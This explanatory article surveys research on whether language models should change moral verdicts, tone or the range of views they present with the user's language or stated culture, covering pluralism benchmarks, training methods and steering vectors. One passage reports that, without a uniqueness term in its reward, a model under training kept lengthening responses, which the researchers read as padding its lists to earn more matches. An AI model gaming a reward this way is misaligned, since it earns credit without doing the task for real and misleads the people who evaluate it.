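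Some explanations that seem to rest on local circumstances fail this test. In the story of the shared shower, the Chinese answer mentioned awkwardness in Chinese families, but the English post also reports that the narrator's husband felt uncomfortable, so there was awkwardness in both versions. The model dismissed it in English as "vague discomfort" but held in Chinese that homeowners may set basic rules. In another of the researchers' hand-picked cases, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a daughter outside his marriage, although her husband has warned her not to. The model faulted her in English for violating her brother's privacy and cleared her in Chinese because she had acted out of concern for "family truth and responsibility", but it cited no local fact in either language.

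The distinction is hardest to apply when the circumstances consist of other people's standards. In some families, a woman who leaves her husband loses her parents' support, and an adviser who ignored this would be reckless. But she loses it only because her parents hold a standard that she may reject. If the model gives full weight to every such reaction, it will end up recommending whatever the people around her would punish her for refusing.

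One solution is to separate moral judgments from advice. The model can say in every language that her parents would be wrong to cut her off, and still advise her to find a job and somewhere to live before she tells them. A fixed verdict is therefore easier to defend for judgments about who acted wrongly than for advice about what to do next.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A more permissive version of the policy would let the reasons vary as well. People do reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes Re³Culture, a dataset in which more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore ranked the values behind their answers to everyday and political questions. In the paper's example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible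 for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant wanted information to be accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant was concerned with social harm and public order.

A model could use such differences to give each user the reason she is likely to find convincing. This is honest if each reason supports the verdict, but in the paternity test case it may not. A model that faults the parents on grounds of equality could tell a user who values loyalty that the ultimatum will divide the family. She might reply that loyalty to the family is why the parents should insist on the test, and by her own values she could be right. If the model picked its argument only because it would persuade her, the policy has become a way to persuade people of a verdict that their values don't lead to.

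Keeping a model's reasoning the same across languages might not keep its verdict the same either. Li and colleagues compared about 13,000 pairs of answers in which a model judged the same version of a story, reasoning once in English and once in Chinese. The verdict changed in 19.3% of all pairs, and still in 14.5% of the quarter whose reasoning was most similar. The rate fell to 2.9% only when the short explanations given with the verdicts were also among the most similar. Some of that drop is to be expected, because an explanation of why someone acted wrongly will naturally differ from an explanation of why she didn't.

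### Telling a model to keep its standards

The simplest way to get a fixed verdict would be to ask for one. Li and colleagues tried this with 30 stories, half from Reddit and half from the Chinese benchmark, and three models. Each model judged the stories under three prompts:

- the standard English prompt;
- the usual Chinese prompt, which told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker;
- a prompt to answer in Chinese without changing its moral standards, applying "exactly the same ethical principles you would use if answering in English".

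The table shows how often the verdicts under each Chinese condition differed from those under the English prompt.

| Model | Usual Chinese prompt | "Same standards" prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 50.0% | 36.7% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.6% | 25.0% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 7.7% | 33% |

The instruction reduced the language effect by 12 to 33%, so most of the reversals remained. These percentages are consistent with a difference of only four stories for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude, so Claude's 33% is probably a drop from three reversals to two. The researchers call the experiment exploratory.

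Its design also makes the effect of the instruction hard to isolate. The "same standards" prompt, as printed, drops the statement that the model is a native Chinese speaker, which may have caused some of the improvement. There is also no reworded English prompt for comparison, so some of the remaining reversals may be close cases in which any change of wording would change the verdict.

The instruction also makes English the standard. In this experiment, an answer succeeds if it matches the verdict the model would have given in English, whether or not that verdict was better. A model told to answer in English with the principles it would use in Chinese could be just as consistent, but the experiment didn't test this. An instruction to keep English standards comes close to confirming what a user who raises the respect objection suspects. A developer could avoid favouring a language by spelling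 out the standard, such as the rule about parents and money above, and giving it to the model in both languages, though someone would still have to choose the rule.

Besides giving instructions, developers could have a model reach its verdict once and then write it up in the user's language. Kelsey Piper noticed Claude doing something similar when it reasoned in English and translated its answer. If the write-up is faithful, the verdict can't vary with the user's language, and the model can still use Persian manners in Persian. But if the model always reaches its verdict in English, English is again the standard.

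Li and colleagues suggest recalibration because the models mostly kept their priorities in Chinese but became more lenient. A developer would adjust how severely the model judges in each language until the averages matched. This might help with Ernie, whose severity shifted a lot, but it would do little for Claude Sonnet 4, whose reversals on the Reddit posts mostly cancelled out in the average.

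### Where a fixed verdict runs out

How much any of this matters depends on the question. To build their dataset, Yao and colleagues needed questions whose answers depend on values, so they had GPT-5.2 sort candidates by what determines a good answer. Applied to the paternity test, their four categories would look like this:

- **Facts decide.** "How accurate is a paternity test before birth?"
- **The stance is fixed and only the expression varies.** "I've decided to refuse the test. How do I tell his parents without starting a fight?"
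- **Values decide.** "Are his parents wrong to demand a test?"
- **Unclear.** "Should I do it?", with no further context.

The fixed-verdict policy works well when the answer depends on facts, if the model has the right local ones. It works even better when the user has already taken a stance. The girlfriend who has decided to refuse needs help only with presentation, such as a respectful opening or a way for the parents to back down, and not the model's opinion of her decision. The improvement from Persian prompts would also be most useful in such cases.

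When the answer depends on values, a developer can still make the model give the same verdict in every language, but the facts won't determine which one. This is a more serious problem for some questions than for others. Yao and colleagues sorted the value questions further into those where one ordering of values dominates, those where several defensible orderings lead to the same decision, and those where they lead to different decisions. The wife who asked whether it was her fault that her husband hit her probably belongs in the first group, and a fixed answer to her is easy to defend. On misinformation, at least two people with different priorities agreed on a decision. The parents' ultimatum seems to be a case where defensible priorities lead to opposite decisions, so a fixed verdict means choosing one of them for everybody.

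A chatbot that followed the policy only where it works would have to recognize these differences itself. On a test set of 100 questions labelled by people, GPT-5.2 chose the right one of the four categories 69 times. It recognized 43 of the 55 questions that values decide and wrongly added seven others. Missing 12 of 55 means that a chatbot relying on this classifier would treat about one value question in five as settled or unclear. (The 55% share is no guide to what people usually ask, because the researchers drew many of their candidates from collections of value-laden questions.)

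### Does tone carry judgment?

Even where a single verdict is defensible, critics can object that tone is part of it. "His parents may have been a little hasty" finds much less fault than "His parents did her a serious wrong." If the Chinese answer is always the gentler one, Chinese users will come away thinking that the parents did almost nothing wrong. Manners can also depend on rank, and a model that follows such customs acts on a view of who owes deference to whom. In one of the taarof scenes, an employee should at first decline when the boss offers coffee, while in another, a chief executive would seem disrespectful if she declined an employee's special tea.

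Defenders can reply that identical wording wouldn't preserve the judgment either. A sentence that sounds frank in English may sound contemptuous when translated word for word, leaving the reader with a harsher verdict than the model gave the English user. On this view, the tone has to change to convey the same judgment. Llama 3's politeness scores partly support this view, since replies that an ordinary classifier rated polite often failed by Persian standards.

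The reply suggests a better test of the policy than comparing words, which would be to ask readers in each language what an answer recommends and how serious it makes the wrong sound. If readers of the Chinese answer report a milder judgment than readers of the English one, the change of tone has changed the verdict. Neither experiment measured this. Li and colleagues required a yes or no, which hides degrees of blame, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues scored whether answers followed custom, without asking what readers took them to mean.

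Keeping the verdict fixed addresses the worry about degrees of blame better than the worry about rank. Korean, for example, requires writers to choose a speech level that expresses respect or familiarity. A model advising a woman in Korean about her mother-in-law therefore has to take some position on deference before it gives any advice. If she dislikes the customary deference, a fixed verdict does not let her avoid it, so she would need to be able to ask for a different style.

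## Can a model present several views or match a population's opinions instead of taking one side?

When people with defensible priorities reach opposite decisions, a model that always gives the same verdict takes one side. Two designs avoid this without asking the user to choose anything. In Overton pluralism, the model presents the reasonable views, and in distributional pluralism, it gives each verdict as often as some population does. With either design, the developer doesn't have to pick a verdict, but still has to decide which views count as reasonable or whose opinions to match.

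### Covering the reasonable views

The target of Overton pluralism is a set. For any contested question, the window is the set of all reasonable answers, and a perfect response would include every one of them. An invented window for the paternity test might contain four:

- The parents acted wrongly, because they treated the girlfriend as a suspect instead of an equal.
- They acted reasonably, because a family may protect its own from a costly mistake.
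- They could fairly ask for a test, but not make their help depend on it.
- The matter belonged to the couple, so the parents should have stayed out of it.

Researchers score a response by its coverage:

coverage = views in the window that the response represents ÷ all views in the window

A response that gave only the first two views would have a coverage of 2/4, or 0.5. A model could raise its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the response's views that are in the window. A response with all four views and four more that nobody holds would have a coverage of 1 but a validity of 4/8, or 0.5.

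A common way to decide whether a response represents a view is to use a text-entailment model, which estimates whether one piece of text implies another. The model compares the response, often sentence by sentence, with each view on a reference list. For example, "A grandchild's mother shouldn't have to prove herself to get help with rent" probably implies the third view, while "The parents could have handled this better" doesn't clearly imply any view on the list.

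Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 participants in the United States and gave each three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented it, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. They counted a model's response as covering a viewpoint if that group gave the response an average rating of at least 4.

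The models covered about 39% of the viewpoints on average. Even pooling the eight responses to each question would have left 31% uncovered. Each question had about 60 participants, though, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them came from only about three people. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

This score weights a view held by three people the same as one held by forty. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted views by popularity, the average rose to 0.48, but a response that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. The models may often fail to represent the majority's view. The researchers also suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

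A model can't present a full range of views if it won't state some of them. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that models will argue for, found that most models could not or would not defend authoritarian positions, whether left-wing or right-wing. Most also would not defend positions that were liberal and economically right-wing. The range of positions that Meta's Llama models would defend widened with each generation. The audit covered politics, not families, but a model that avoids arguments from authority might also make a weak case for the parents.

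### Training a model to cover more

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present several views without being asked. Their data consist of everyday situations, each with at least five views attached. In the first stage of training, the models imitated about 16,000 example responses, each with a list of views followed by a summary for the reader. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a formula scores each one, and the training makes those that beat the group's average more likely. The formula has three parts:

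reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Coverage depends on how many of the reference views the model's list matches. A separate model measures how similar each listed view is to each reference view. Two views match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and they are similar enough. Each view can be matched only once, so a vague sentence such as "family is important" can't earn credit for three views. Without this rule, the score of a model with 3 billion parameters fell from 54.6 to 39.4 on situations with five views.

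Uniqueness depends on the share of listed views that differ from one another. When the researchers removed uniqueness, coverage barely changed, but the responses kept getting longer during training. They interpret this as the model padding its list to get more matches.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and for two stronger competitors, GPT-5.4 and Modular Pluralism. In Modular Pluralism, a main model summarizes messages from several smaller models, each trained on texts from a different community. The first score is the average entailment probability, in percent, on the researchers' own test. The second comes from an automated version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

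| System | Own test | Poole-Dayan benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B, but the trained model beat GPT-5.4 only on the first test. The reference views in that test came from the same dataset as the training data, which gave the trained model an advantage in wording as well as substance. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the second test.

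A more serious limitation is that a language model wrote the reference views, which people then reviewed. Fu and colleagues warn that these views may lean towards the values of majority groups. A model that matched them perfectly would cover the views another model attributes to people.

### Asking one model or combining several

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health questions, where religion and culture often divide people. The Overton part of its benchmark has 1,649 situations, such as "Abstain from vaccination", each with a list of relevant values (here health, autonomy and the duty to protect others). It used an entailment model to measure the percentage of those values that each response covered.

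Simply prompting one model to consider diverse perspectives did better than Modular Pluralism for the aligned versions of all eight models, which have been trained from text predictors into assistants. Google's Gemma-7B covered 40.6% of the values with prompting and 22.2% with Modular Pluralism, while ChatGPT covered 32.2% and 18.1%. The paper claims the same result for the unaligned versions, but in its table Modular Pluralism is ahead for two of the eight.

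Many views seem to have been lost in the summary. The community models' messages together covered about 48% of the values, while the aligned models' final responses covered between 15% and 25%. Consulting a model for each culture helps little if the final step drops most of the views in their messages. In a preliminary test, using community models built around cultures instead raised LLaMA2-7B's coverage only from 15.2% to 17.6% and helped two other models even less.

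Length explains part of the gap, because the entailment model checks one sentence at a time and each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. Gemma's prompted responses averaged 17.9 sentences, against 9.0 with Modular Pluralism. But when people and GPT-4 compared 100 pairs of responses, prompting beat Modular Pluralism more often than the other two alternatives did, with both kinds of judge. People were more favourable to Modular Pluralism than GPT-4 was.

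The advantage of prompting may not extend beyond health. On Fu and colleagues' test of everyday situations, Modular Pluralism did as well as a prompted GPT-5.4 and much better than a prompted Qwen3-8B.

### False balance, length and indecision

Critics of Overton pluralism worry that it treats indefensible views as equal to defensible ones. If a wife asks whether it was her fault that her husband hit her, a list of perspectives would be a terrible answer. Defenders can reply that Overton pluralism includes only reasonable views, and that some questions have only one.

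Whether this reply works depends on what "reasonable" means. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use Sorensen and colleagues' definition, under which a view is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition admits the view that a husband may hit his wife, wherever enough people hold it. To exclude that view, a developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on popularity, and would in effect be choosing a fixed verdict on this question. That choice is easy to defend here, but the model then has to recognize which questions deserve one answer and which deserve several. GPT-5.2 made many mistakes on that task in Yao and colleagues' test.

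A milder worry is that a response presenting several views can misrepresent how common each one is. A question about gun control in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study produced six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, while about 5% held a mixed position. Giving these two views equal space would mislead readers, but a response could avoid this by stating roughly how many people hold each view and in which population.

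A model that covers more views doesn't necessarily seem more balanced. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores for viewpoint coverage with another study's ratings of political slant. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), perhaps because a bland centrist answer looks neutral but leaves out most people's views. The comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could easily be chance.

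Length is a more practical problem, because few people with a family crisis want to read ten perspectives on it. Fu and colleagues report that their trained models wrote much shorter responses than the untrained ones, so better coverage doesn't require longer text. But the trained Qwen3-8B scored 57.8 on situations with five views and 41.2 on those with ten. When a situation has many views, a response of readable length will leave some out.

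Finally, several views may not help someone who has to decide. If the girlfriend must answer the parents by Friday, reading the four views only confirms that people disagree. A better Overton response would explain what the disagreement depends on. She has a reason to take the test if she believes that one test would end the parents' suspicion, but a reason to refuse if she expects further conditions afterwards. The response could also include advice that makes sense on any of the views, such as finding out whether she could pay her rent without the parents' help. If she still wanted a recommendation, she could ask for one from a perspective she names, which is steerable pluralism.

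The coverage scores don't measure whether this kind of response helps people decide. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked participants whether they felt represented, but a person can feel well represented by a response that doesn't help her decide. Fu and colleagues found that training raised Qwen3-8B's average rating for helpfulness and four other qualities from 4.37 to 4.73, but the ratings came from GPT-5.4, not from people using the responses to make a decision.

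### Whose window?

The definition of a reasonable view refers to "the population" without specifying which one. A view that many people hold in one country may have almost no supporters in another, so the range of reasonable views depends on the population chosen. If a model chooses the population by the language of the prompt, it is still adapting to language, but in a way that is harder to notice.

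Suppose the English response to the paternity test gives the first, third and fourth views above, while the Chinese response gives the second and third and adds that the couple should marry before anyone discusses money. Neither response takes a side, but the English one omits the best argument for the parents and the Chinese one omits the argument from equality. Readers of either response would probably assume its list was complete, whereas a user who compared two opposite verdicts would at least know that something was wrong.

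The condition for explicit adaptation therefore has to apply to the window as well as to the verdict:

window(question, English, setting) = window(question, Chinese, setting)

The flip rate can't test this, because an Overton response has no single verdict to flip. Researchers could instead list the views in each language version and count those that appear in only one. They would also need to compare emphasis, because a response with four paragraphs on the parents' fears and one sentence on the girlfriend's dignity covers both views, but few readers would call it even-handed.

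There is some reason to expect the window to shift. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), which compares models' responses with claims people make in real online discussions, found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed her beliefs. If a model treats Chinese as a hint about the user's beliefs, it could also cover fewer views for everyone who writes in Chinese. The experiments described so far can't settle this, because *VITAL* is only in English and the views that made up each window in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study came entirely from English speakers in the United States, although 45 of its 60 questions came from people in many countries.

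Wu and Bodhwani's survey shows that there is little work on this problem. They classify research by what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments define success. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 were specific enough about both to classify, and some of these fit more than one category.

| Goal | A whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
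| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The four Overton entries are the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the study by Fu and colleagues, the study based on crowd discussions, and *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). The last compares models' open-ended writing with individual human responses to find what the models leave out. None of the four measures a separate window for each country or group. The empty cells don't prove that nobody has tried, because the review's criteria were strict and only one person coded each work.

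Wu and Bodhwani call windows for particular groups "one immediate opportunity". They propose asking several well-sampled groups the same question, collecting candidate views from each, and then asking every group which views it finds defensible. Researchers could then see where the windows overlap, and a stereotype would get no credit unless members of the group supported it.

One worldwide window would be simpler and would treat everyone alike, but a developer would have to decide which views to include. A threshold based on world population favours large countries. In a country of five million people, a view held by 40% has two million supporters, or about 0.025% of humanity, and any workable threshold would exclude it. Including every view that is reasonable somewhere would keep such views, but it would make the list long and add views most users would find abhorrent.

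A separate range of reasonable views for each group would be shorter and more familiar to readers. But the model would need to know which group the user belongs to, and if it guessed from the user's language, the adaptation would again be hidden. Even a correct guess could leave out the view the user wants. For example, a woman who objects to her family's customs may be looking for a view that her own society treats as unreasonable.

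For moral advice, presenting the same range of views in every language, with labels, looks better than either of these. The labels would show which views are widely shared and which belong mainly to particular groups. They would need to come from survey data, because a model that supplied them from memory might present a stereotype as a fact about Chinese families.

### Matching a population

Distributional pluralism has a more exact target. For a given question and group, the model should give each answer about as often as people in the group do:

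P_model(answer | question, group) ≈ P_people(answer | question, group)

In an invented survey about the paternity test, 60% of a population side with the parents, 30% fault them, and 10% think it was acceptable for them to ask for the test but not to withhold their help. A model asked the same question in many separate conversations gives these answers 90%, 8% and 2% of the time.

| | Side with parents | Fault parents | Fair to ask, wrong to withhold help |
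|---|---|---|---|
| Population (P) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model (Q) | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Average of the two (M) | 75% | 19% | 6% |

The usual measure of the gap is the Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

KL(P‖M) = sum over the answers of P × log₂(P / M)

Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as one distribution differs more from another. In the example, KL(P‖M) is 0.078 and KL(Q‖M) is 0.105. Their average is 0.092, and the square root of that average is the distance, about 0.30. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

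Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can score well while leaving out a minority view. If the model answered 60%, 40% and 0%, the distance would fall to about 0.23, but the model would never give the third view. They recommend reporting separately whether any credible answer has disappeared.

The exaggerated majority in the example is realistic. Shetty and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its answers more evenly, and found that the aligned version had lower entropy than the unaligned one for seven of eight models. For Gemma-7B, entropy fell from 1.54 to 0.33. Alignment, the training that makes a model a useful assistant, seems to make it favour one answer more strongly. On the study's health questions, the unaligned models generally matched human opinion better.

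A model that matched the population perfectly would still give strange advice, because each user would see only one answer drawn from the distribution, with no sign that the next user might get a different one. In the example, a user who asked twice would get a different answer 54% of the time. The same would be true if she asked first in English and then in Chinese, even if the language had no effect. To detect an effect of language, researchers would have to compare the distribution of answers in each language instead of counting how often the answer changes.

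Matching a population's opinions is also a poor way to give people answers they agree with. If members of this population asked a perfectly matched model, 46% would hear their own view (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If the model always answered in the parents' favor, 60% would. Matching represents minorities fairly across all the answers, but it gives their views to people at random, most of whom don't hold them.

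This randomness does no harm in surveys and simulations. A researcher testing a questionnaire or estimating how a public might react to a new law needs thousands of answers with the right spread, and it doesn't matter who gets which answer. A chatbot could also use the survey result directly by telling the girlfriend that about 60% of people in a named country would side with the parents, which might be useful to know before she meets them. This is a report about opinion, much like an Overton response with percentages, and she doesn't have to take it as a verdict.

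### Which population should a Spanish prompt stand for?

A model that matches a population's opinions without asking the user anything needs a rule for choosing the population, and the obvious candidate is the language of the prompt. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. For each country, they measured the similarity between the model's answers and the public's as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions.

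"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" tested one model from Anthropic, trained mostly on English text. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't change this. Asking how someone from a named country would respond usually moved the answers towards that country's.

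Naming a country in the prompt sometimes moved the model's answers much too far. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable. The model gave that answer only 0.8% of the time by default, but 73.9% of the time when the prompt mentioned someone from Russia, which left it further from the Russian figure than before. The model also chose "acceptable" only 0.5% of the time, although 42.1% of Russians did, so its answers made a divided public look much more conservative than it was.

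That model is old, but studies of newer models had mostly similar results. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, naming the country often changed the advice more than switching the language did, and naming Japan made the match with survey opinion worse, much as naming Russia had with the older model. The exceptions were Hindi prompts and Persian politeness, where the language had most of the effect. All of these studies compared average scores, so they don't show whether naming the country or switching the language produces the right spread of opinion within a country.

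Even if a model responded perfectly to the language of a prompt, someone would have to define the population that language represents. Spanish might represent all Spanish speakers, in which case Mexico would count for far more than Uruguay. It might also represent each Spanish-speaking country equally, or only the company's Spanish-speaking customers, who are probably younger and richer than their neighbours. Each choice would give a different distribution of opinions, and survey data can't show which is right.

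Pooling countries can also produce a figure that describes none of them. If 80% of people in one country side with the parents and 20% do in another of the same size, the pooled figure is 50%. Wu and Bodhwani use the same numbers to show that a model could give each country the other's opinions and still match the pooled figure exactly. This is a practical concern in Arabic, because the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested in Arabic often gave one answer on behalf of all 14 Arabic-speaking countries.

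Smaller groups would avoid some of this averaging, but surveys have fewer respondents from each. The woman in Lyon who writes to her grandmother in Arabic could be counted among French adults, Arabic speakers, or French women with Moroccan parents. The last group may fit her best, but a national survey might include only a few dozen such women, too few to estimate reliably how they divide over the paternity test.

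## What happens when the user names the culture?

The woman in Lyon could tell the model herself which group she belongs with. This would be steerable pluralism. To answer faithfully from the perspective she names, the model would have to change more than its verdict. If she asks for a view of the paternity test that puts family loyalty first, people who hold that view should recognize the answer as theirs, including any doubts they have about the parents. The model should also give the same perspective in Arabic and French. Researchers have found models both ignoring the requested perspective and caricaturing it.

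### Four ways to steer a model

The simplest method is cultural prompting, in which the user writes a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". It works with any chatbot, but the user has to rely on what the model associates with living in Turkey.

Instead of naming the perspective, a user can include a few example questions in the prompt with answers from people who hold it, and the model continues the pattern. This is called few-shot prompting. Before asking about the paternity test, a developer might insert three answers from people who put loyalty first, about, for example, lending money to a brother. Three answers can easily give a lopsided idea of a group, so it matters who picks them.

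Adapters change the model itself. Developers freeze the original model and train small sets of extra weights that adjust its calculations. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, argue that a single set of weights trained on conflicting opinions drifts towards an average that suits nobody. They trained eight adapters instead. Their system converts a description such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand" into numbers, and a component called a router uses these numbers and the question to choose two adapters. In each adapted layer of the model:

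output = original output + g₁ × (first adapter's output) + g₂ × (second adapter's output)

The weights g₁ and g₂ add up to 1. The router learns which adapters to combine for each country. No adapter is reserved for one country, and countries from the same cultural region mostly ended up sharing adapters.

Steering vectors also work inside the model but need no training. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers run many prompts with a cultural context (the set D⁺) and without one (D⁻), and subtract the average activations:

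v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) over D⁺ − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x) over D⁻

Here h(x) is the activation for prompt x at one layer, at the last position in the prompt. While the model writes its answer, they add the difference back:

new h(x) = h(x) + α × v

The number α sets how strongly the vector changes the activations. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) when the prompt included "I live in Turkey" and (1, 2) when it didn't. The vector would be the difference, (2, −1). With α = 2, adding twice this vector to an activation of (0, 4) from a prompt that never mentions Turkey would give (4, 2).

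Sun and colleagues compared three of these methods by having two small models predict answers to World Values Survey questions from a demographic profile. Distance in this table measures how far the distribution of the model's answers is from the distribution of human answers, so lower is better.

| | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Distance, Llama 3.1 8B | Distance, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
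| Unmodified model | 32.4% | 31.7% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Profile as a persona in the prompt | 37.1% | 34.9% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Three examples from similar people | 27.5% | 28.1% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Adapters | 50.5% | 50.6% | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The persona helped a little. With the examples, the overall spread of the model's answers was closer to the human spread, but the model got fewer answers right than it did unmodified. The adapters did best, but they had trained on answers from the same survey, so the comparison with prompting is uneven. Ordinary training of the whole model on those answers already reached about 45%.

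For demographic profiles that the adapters had not seen in training, Qwen's accuracy was still 48.1%. Even the best system got about half the answers wrong. Larger models might do better, but much of what a person thinks probably can't be predicted from her country, religion and age. Sun and colleagues also choose adapters based on the user's demographic profile, so a user whose values differ from those of similar people has no way to tell the system.

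### Stating the country or relying on the language

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much a stated country adds to what the language already conveys. They built a set of nearly 12,000 two-option items, usually with one American answer and one from another country. One item asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here" and offers rakı and whiskey. Others ask for the user's likely name or city. They tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and calculated:

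gap = accuracy (English question, country stated) − accuracy (translated question, no country stated)

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It tended to be smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in Google's Gemma 2 9B to 22 in Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Aya was therefore right at most 32% of the time when the Bengali text was its only clue to the culture, while guessing would give 50%. It either tended to choose the American option or often failed to give a usable answer.

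The formula changes both the country and the language, so a model that is weak in Bengali will show a large gap. GPT-4o's gap instead comes from declining to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions when no country was stated. Declining to guess where a stranger lives is reasonable, even if it looks like failure in a benchmark. A chatbot that asked the user where she lives would be close to explicit adaptation.

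Models could infer a culture from one word. Putting "baklava" or "lira", for example, before the question closed much of the gap for all the models and languages. This helps with quiz questions about drinks, but a woman who mentions baklava while describing a quarrel with her in-laws hasn't asked for Turkish values. If passing mentions affect a model's judgments in the same way, a culture setting would have to override them as well as the language of the prompt.

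All seven models date from 2024, and most of the items test knowledge. People in Turkey can agree that rakı is a common drink and still disagree about the paternity test. Jeripity Venkata's audit is more relevant to advice, and it found that stating a country sometimes moved the answers in the wrong direction.

### More local, but more alike

Stating the country made responses more alike when Veselovsky and colleagues asked for open-ended writing. They gave five of the models 24 prompts, such as one for a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each. They then scored how similar the responses to the same prompt were, with higher scores meaning more alike.

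| | Language only | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The increase for GPT-4o is about the size of the measurement error, but the other increases are larger. Some of the increase is harmless, since thirty stories set in Turkey will share place names and food. But GPT-4o, used as the judge, also rated the responses as more stereotyped when the prompt stated the country. No one from these cultures checked its ratings.

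In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in a much larger collection of texts. They had seven models write short passages in 13 languages about people's food, clothes, books and other everyday things, then looked up every item mentioned in the database Wikidata. Naming one of 19 countries usually raised the share of items that came from that country, most of all when the prompt was in English. But when English prompts about books named the United States, 499 of 500 texts mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*, so the texts matched the country but showed little variety.

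Writing in the country's own language gave slightly more variety, with an average of 26.5 different items against 23.6 in other languages, though there were many exceptions. This favours language as a cue, since a user who writes in Hindi may get a wider range of Indian books than one who writes about India in English. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out values, where a loss of variety would do more damage. Mentioning the same novel every time is dull, but giving every Turkish woman the same view of her parents-in-law would imply to many of them that their own view isn't Turkish.

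### Steering from the inside

Veselovsky and colleagues proposed steering vectors as a way to get local answers without these losses. They first looked for the layers where culture affects the answer. One layer at a time, they copied activations from a prompt with a cultural cue into a run without one and checked whether the answer became local. In Gemma 2 9B, this happened between layers 23 and 30, whether the cue was the language or a stated country. The model apparently handles both cues in the same layers, but language had a weaker effect.

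This table shows how often Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer under each method.

| | Language only | Steering vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100% |
| Names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Everyday customs, written by OpenAI's o1 | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench, an existing culture quiz | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

For cities, steering recovered about two thirds of the benefit of stating the country, but it recovered only about a fifth for the questions on customs and a sixth for CulturalBench. Customs are closer to values than city names are, so steering may also recover little of the benefit for moral advice.

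The steered writing stayed varied. Averaged over the five languages, similarity was 0.331 with language alone, 0.338 with steering and 0.372 with a stated country. Steering's advantage over stating the country may be partly due to its weaker effect, since a model that localizes less is also less likely to repeat itself.

The claim that steering reduces stereotypes is less certain. GPT-4o judged the steered texts less stereotyped than those produced with a stated country in four of the five languages (all but French), and more faithful to the culture in all but Turkish. But the published margins of error overlap in most of these comparisons. The drop in stereotyping is clear only for American culture, and the gain in faithfulness only for Bengali.

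The printed samples also contain mistakes that a reader from the country would notice at once. When the model was asked in English for a traditional dance while steered towards Turkey, it described the dabke, which it correctly placed in the Levant. When steered towards Bangladesh, it chose a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. Both times, the vector seems to have moved the model to roughly the right part of the world. A similar error in moral advice would be much harder to spot.

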